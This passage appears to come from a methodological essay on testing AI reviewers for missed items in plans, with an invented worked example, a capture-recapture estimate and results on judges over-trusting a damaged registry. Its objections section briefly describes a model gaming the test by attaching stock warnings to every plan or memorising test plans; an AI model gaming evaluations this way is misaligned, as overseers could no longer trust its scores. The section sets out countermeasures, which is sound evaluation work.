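The listed run uses new conversations so that the list can't influence the open answers. Each question covers one essential item, such as "Does this plan explain how to return to the old system if the new one fails?" The reviewer says whether the item is present, absent, or not necessary for this plan, and quotes the passage if it is present. Comparing the open and listed answers about a removed item shows where the reviewer went wrong.

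| Open run | Listed run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the omission | "Absent" | The reviewer can find this omission unaided |
| Doesn't report it | "Absent" | It didn't think of the item, or considered it unimportant |
| Doesn't report it | "Present" | It can't tell that the item is absent, perhaps because it accepts a passing mention |
| Reports the omission | "Present" | Its answers are inconsistent, or the question is too loose |

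The second row covers two failures, because a reviewer may not think of an item or may think of it and dismiss it. DeLucia and colleagues found judges dismissing items when they assessed medical answers. The evaluator can separate the two failures by asking the reviewer afterwards how much the item's absence would matter to the manager.

The listed run uses a separate question for each item because judges in OmissionBench did much better when they gave a verdict on each fact than when they got a list of facts and gave a single score. The items also have to be concrete. When Fox and colleagues had a judge score several general qualities of a note separately, the judge's paired discrimination on omissions was only 0.568.

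### Judging flags that aren't on the list

In the open run, the reviewer will probably report gaps that are not on the list. Some will be mistakes, but others may be essentials that both engineers forgot. A test that ignores these unlisted gaps can measure only how many known faults the reviewer finds, a limitation that *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents* acknowledges in its own framework.

When a reviewer flags a missing item that isn't on the checklist, two people who know the subject should judge the flag without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. If the item is in the plan, the flag is a false absence claim. If it isn't, they decide whether the manager would need it. If so, the evaluator adds the item to the checklist, corrects the plans that were meant to be complete, and repeats the test.

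Using a model for this job could favour reviewers that sound technical. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts on reviews of scientific papers with those of experts. The AI judge rejected 41 correct comments, 29 of them from human reviewers, and accepted 13 incorrect ones, ten of them from AI reviewers. It tended to accept AI comments that named specific technical concepts, and it penalised people for informal or vague wording.

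### A worked example

The company tests one reviewer on 100 plans. Forty are complete, including ten decoys. The other 60 are copies of these, each missing one of the 20 items on the list. Some plans have two copies. The missing item is critical in 20 copies, serious in 25 and lesser in 15.

On the first attempt, the reviewer keeps reporting that the plans don't say when to delete the old copy of the customers' data. The two adjudicators agree that the manager would need to know this. The evaluator adds the item to the list and to every plan, then starts again. The table shows the invented results of the second attempt.

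| | Open run | Listed run |
|---|---|---|
| Removed items reported, of 60 | 24 (40%) | 48 (80%) |
| Critical items, of 20 | 4 (20%) | 15 (75%) |
| Serious items, of 25 | 8 (32%) | 20 (80%) |
| Lesser items, of 15 | 12 (80%) | 13 (87%) |
| Materiality-weighted detection | 30% | 78% |
| Ordinary complete plans flagged, of 30 | 6 (20%) | 9 (30%) |
| Decoys flagged, of 10 | 4 (40%) | 7 (70%) |
| All complete plans flagged, of 40 | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) |

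The weighted score uses the weights that GAMUT gives to its three grades of importance:

weighted detection = 0.6 × critical rate + 0.3 × serious rate + 0.1 × lesser rate

For the open run, the weighted rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 32% + 0.1 × 80%, or 29.6%. This is lower than the plain rate of 40% because half of the items the reviewer found were lesser ones. The evaluator chooses the weights and should fix them before seeing any results.

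The next table shows how the two runs overlap.

| | Reported in the listed run | Missed in the listed run |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the open run | 21 | 3 |
| Missed in the open run | 27 | 9 |

The reviewer missed 36 removed items in the open run but recognised 27 of them as absent when they were named. Its main weakness is therefore thinking of the right items or seeing that they matter, so the company should give it the list. Luck explains little of the improvement. The list has 21 essentials with the added item, so the listed run included 830 checks on the complete plans for items that were present. The reviewer wrongly answered "absent" in 12 of these checks (1.4%). At that rate, it would get only about one of the 60 removed items right by chance.

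The reviewer missed nine items both with and without the list. Five of them were critical, so a person should still check those items. The reviewer also flagged seven of the ten decoys when it had the list, which suggests that the conditions on the list need clearer wording.

Another reviewer might also score 40% in the open run but only 45% in the listed run. It would usually fail to notice that an item was missing even when asked about it. A better list wouldn't help much, but a model that reads long documents more reliably might.

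One hundred plans can show a large difference between the runs, but results for the smaller groups are very uncertain. For example, finding 4 of 20 critical items is consistent with a true detection rate from about 8% to 42%.

### Estimating what both authors missed

Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many essentials neither author wrote down. The method comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ items, and m items appear on both, then

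estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one engineer lists 24 essentials, the other lists 20, and 16 are on both lists. The second engineer found 16 of the first one's 24 items, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of all essentials, her 20 items are two-thirds of a total of 30. Together the lists contain 28 different items, so an estimated two essentials are on neither list.

Real lists can overlap much less. Shebl and colleagues studied two groups that analyzed treatment with the same two antibiotics. Each group listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 147 possible failures, of which about 64 would be on neither list.

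The estimate assumes that an item on one author's list is no more or less likely than any other essential to be on the other author's list. This is rarely true, because some essentials are obvious and others are obscure. Suppose there are 40 essentials, 20 obvious and 20 obscure. Each engineer lists 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones, which makes 22 items. On average, 17 will be on both lists, so the estimated total is 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28. The two lists contain 27 different items, so the engineers missed 13 essentials, but the estimate implies they missed only one or two.

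Shared training makes this worse, since two engineers who learned from the same textbook will tend to forget the same things. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, calls dependence between lists the method's known failure and notes that the estimate needs an assumption the data can't test. Using list authors from different backgrounds makes that assumption more plausible.

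The estimate can also be too high. If one author writes "rollback" and the other writes "way to restore service", someone comparing the lists carelessly will count them as different items. In the first example, missing four such matches would reduce the overlap from 16 to 12 and raise the estimate from 30 to 40. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that researchers never catch again, and inflate the population estimate.

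An estimate far above the number of items on the combined list is a good reason to ask a third author. Even a close match doesn't show that the list is complete, so the evaluator should report, for example, that a reviewer found 40% of the omissions on the list, not 40% of all omissions.

### When a reviewer trusts an incomplete list

An incomplete list could also make a reviewer overlook things it would have found without it. Shah and colleagues tested something similar by giving their judges a registry of which RFCs had replaced which. With a correct registry, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. They then deleted half the links, so the registry listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges could still see the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents.

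A program that looks up each citation in the damaged registry would catch 24 of the 48 faults. Gemma 4 26B caught 23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 25, so these two judges added almost nothing to the lookup. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 33 each, but all four judges did worse than they had without a registry. The table shows how many of the 24 faults with deleted links each judge caught.

| Judge | No registry | Damaged registry | Damaged registry with a warning |
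|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |

Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't restore the lost catches. Warning the judges that the registry was incomplete restored most of the catches for three judges, but also brought back false alarms. With the damaged registry, GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 decoys before the warning and eight after it. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the registry to trusting the texts, instead of weighing one against the other.

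Shah and colleagues can't say why the judges followed the registry. Trusting an official record is often sensible, and the correct entries prevented many false alarms. The test is also small, although all four judges again caught fewer problems when the researchers deleted a different, partly overlapping half of the links.

Unlike a registry, a checklist doesn't assert that items outside it are unnecessary. But a reviewer may treat it as if it did, much as people who saw a shortened fault tree made too little allowance for the missing branches. An evaluator can test this by removing a quarter of the checklist items, giving the reviewer the rest at once, and asking whether anything else is missing. If the reviewer finds fewer of the unlisted omissions than it did in the open run, the company should keep the open question as a separate step when it uses the reviewer.

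### Objections

Developers who know the list could train a model to do well on it. This is a problem if the model does well only on the items it has practised, though a model that learns to notice missing rollback steps in new plans has gained a useful skill. To check for this, the evaluator can keep some essentials secret and compare detection on the secret and public items within each grade. She should also use new plans for each test, because a model may have memorised the old ones.

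A reviewer could find most of the removed items by attaching the same 50 standard warnings to every plan. The evaluator can detect this with the complete twins, because the reviewer would flag them all too, and a limit of ten comments per plan would force it to choose. Plan writers can also use boilerplate, such as "We will roll back if necessary," so the list should define what counts as present. For rollback, that might be the steps, the latest time to start them and the name of the person who decides. The evaluator could also replace some rollback steps with the vague line to see whether the reviewer accepts it.

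The amount of work is a more serious difficulty. GAMUT reports that general annotators couldn't improve on the model's draft rubrics, so a small in-house team had to revise them. The company's two engineers would also have to check more than 100 attempted removals and judge every flag that isn't on the list. They can reuse the list for every migration plan, but the work is hard to justify for a kind of document that the company writes once a year.

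A checklist for a novel plan is even harder to write, because there may be no standards or past failures to draw on. Lists for similar plans will cover some of it, and the guide words from hazard analysis can suggest more. The two authors' lists may overlap very little, but the evaluator then at least knows that people don't yet agree on what such a plan needs. Even a high score on those lists would be weak evidence that the reviewer can find the plan's most important gap, because it may be one that nobody has thought of.

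### Cheaper versions

An evaluator who can't afford the whole design can drop parts of it, depending on what she needs to know.

| Cheaper test | What it can't show | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Listed run only, with a published checklist | Whether the reviewer would think of the items itself | The reviewer will always have the checklist |
| Open run only, on 20 flawed plans and their twins | Why the reviewer misses things | The evaluator wants to know whether a larger test is worthwhile |
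| A list drafted by a model and revised by one expert | Gaps that the model and the expert share | Mistakes are cheap, or the aim is a rough comparison of two reviewers |
| Past reviewers' comments as the answer key, as FilingLoop used SEC staff letters | How many of the reviewer's extra comments are false alarms | Good records exist and misses are the main worry |

Twenty pairs can reveal only a large effect. If the reviewer flags only the flawed plan in six pairs, never flags only the twin, and treats both plans alike in the other 14, the result is barely enough to suggest that it can tell the plans apart. A reviewer that couldn't would split those six pairs this unevenly, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

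The twins are worth keeping even in the smallest test. The evaluator already has them, because she made the flawed copies from them, and running the reviewer on 20 more plans costs little.
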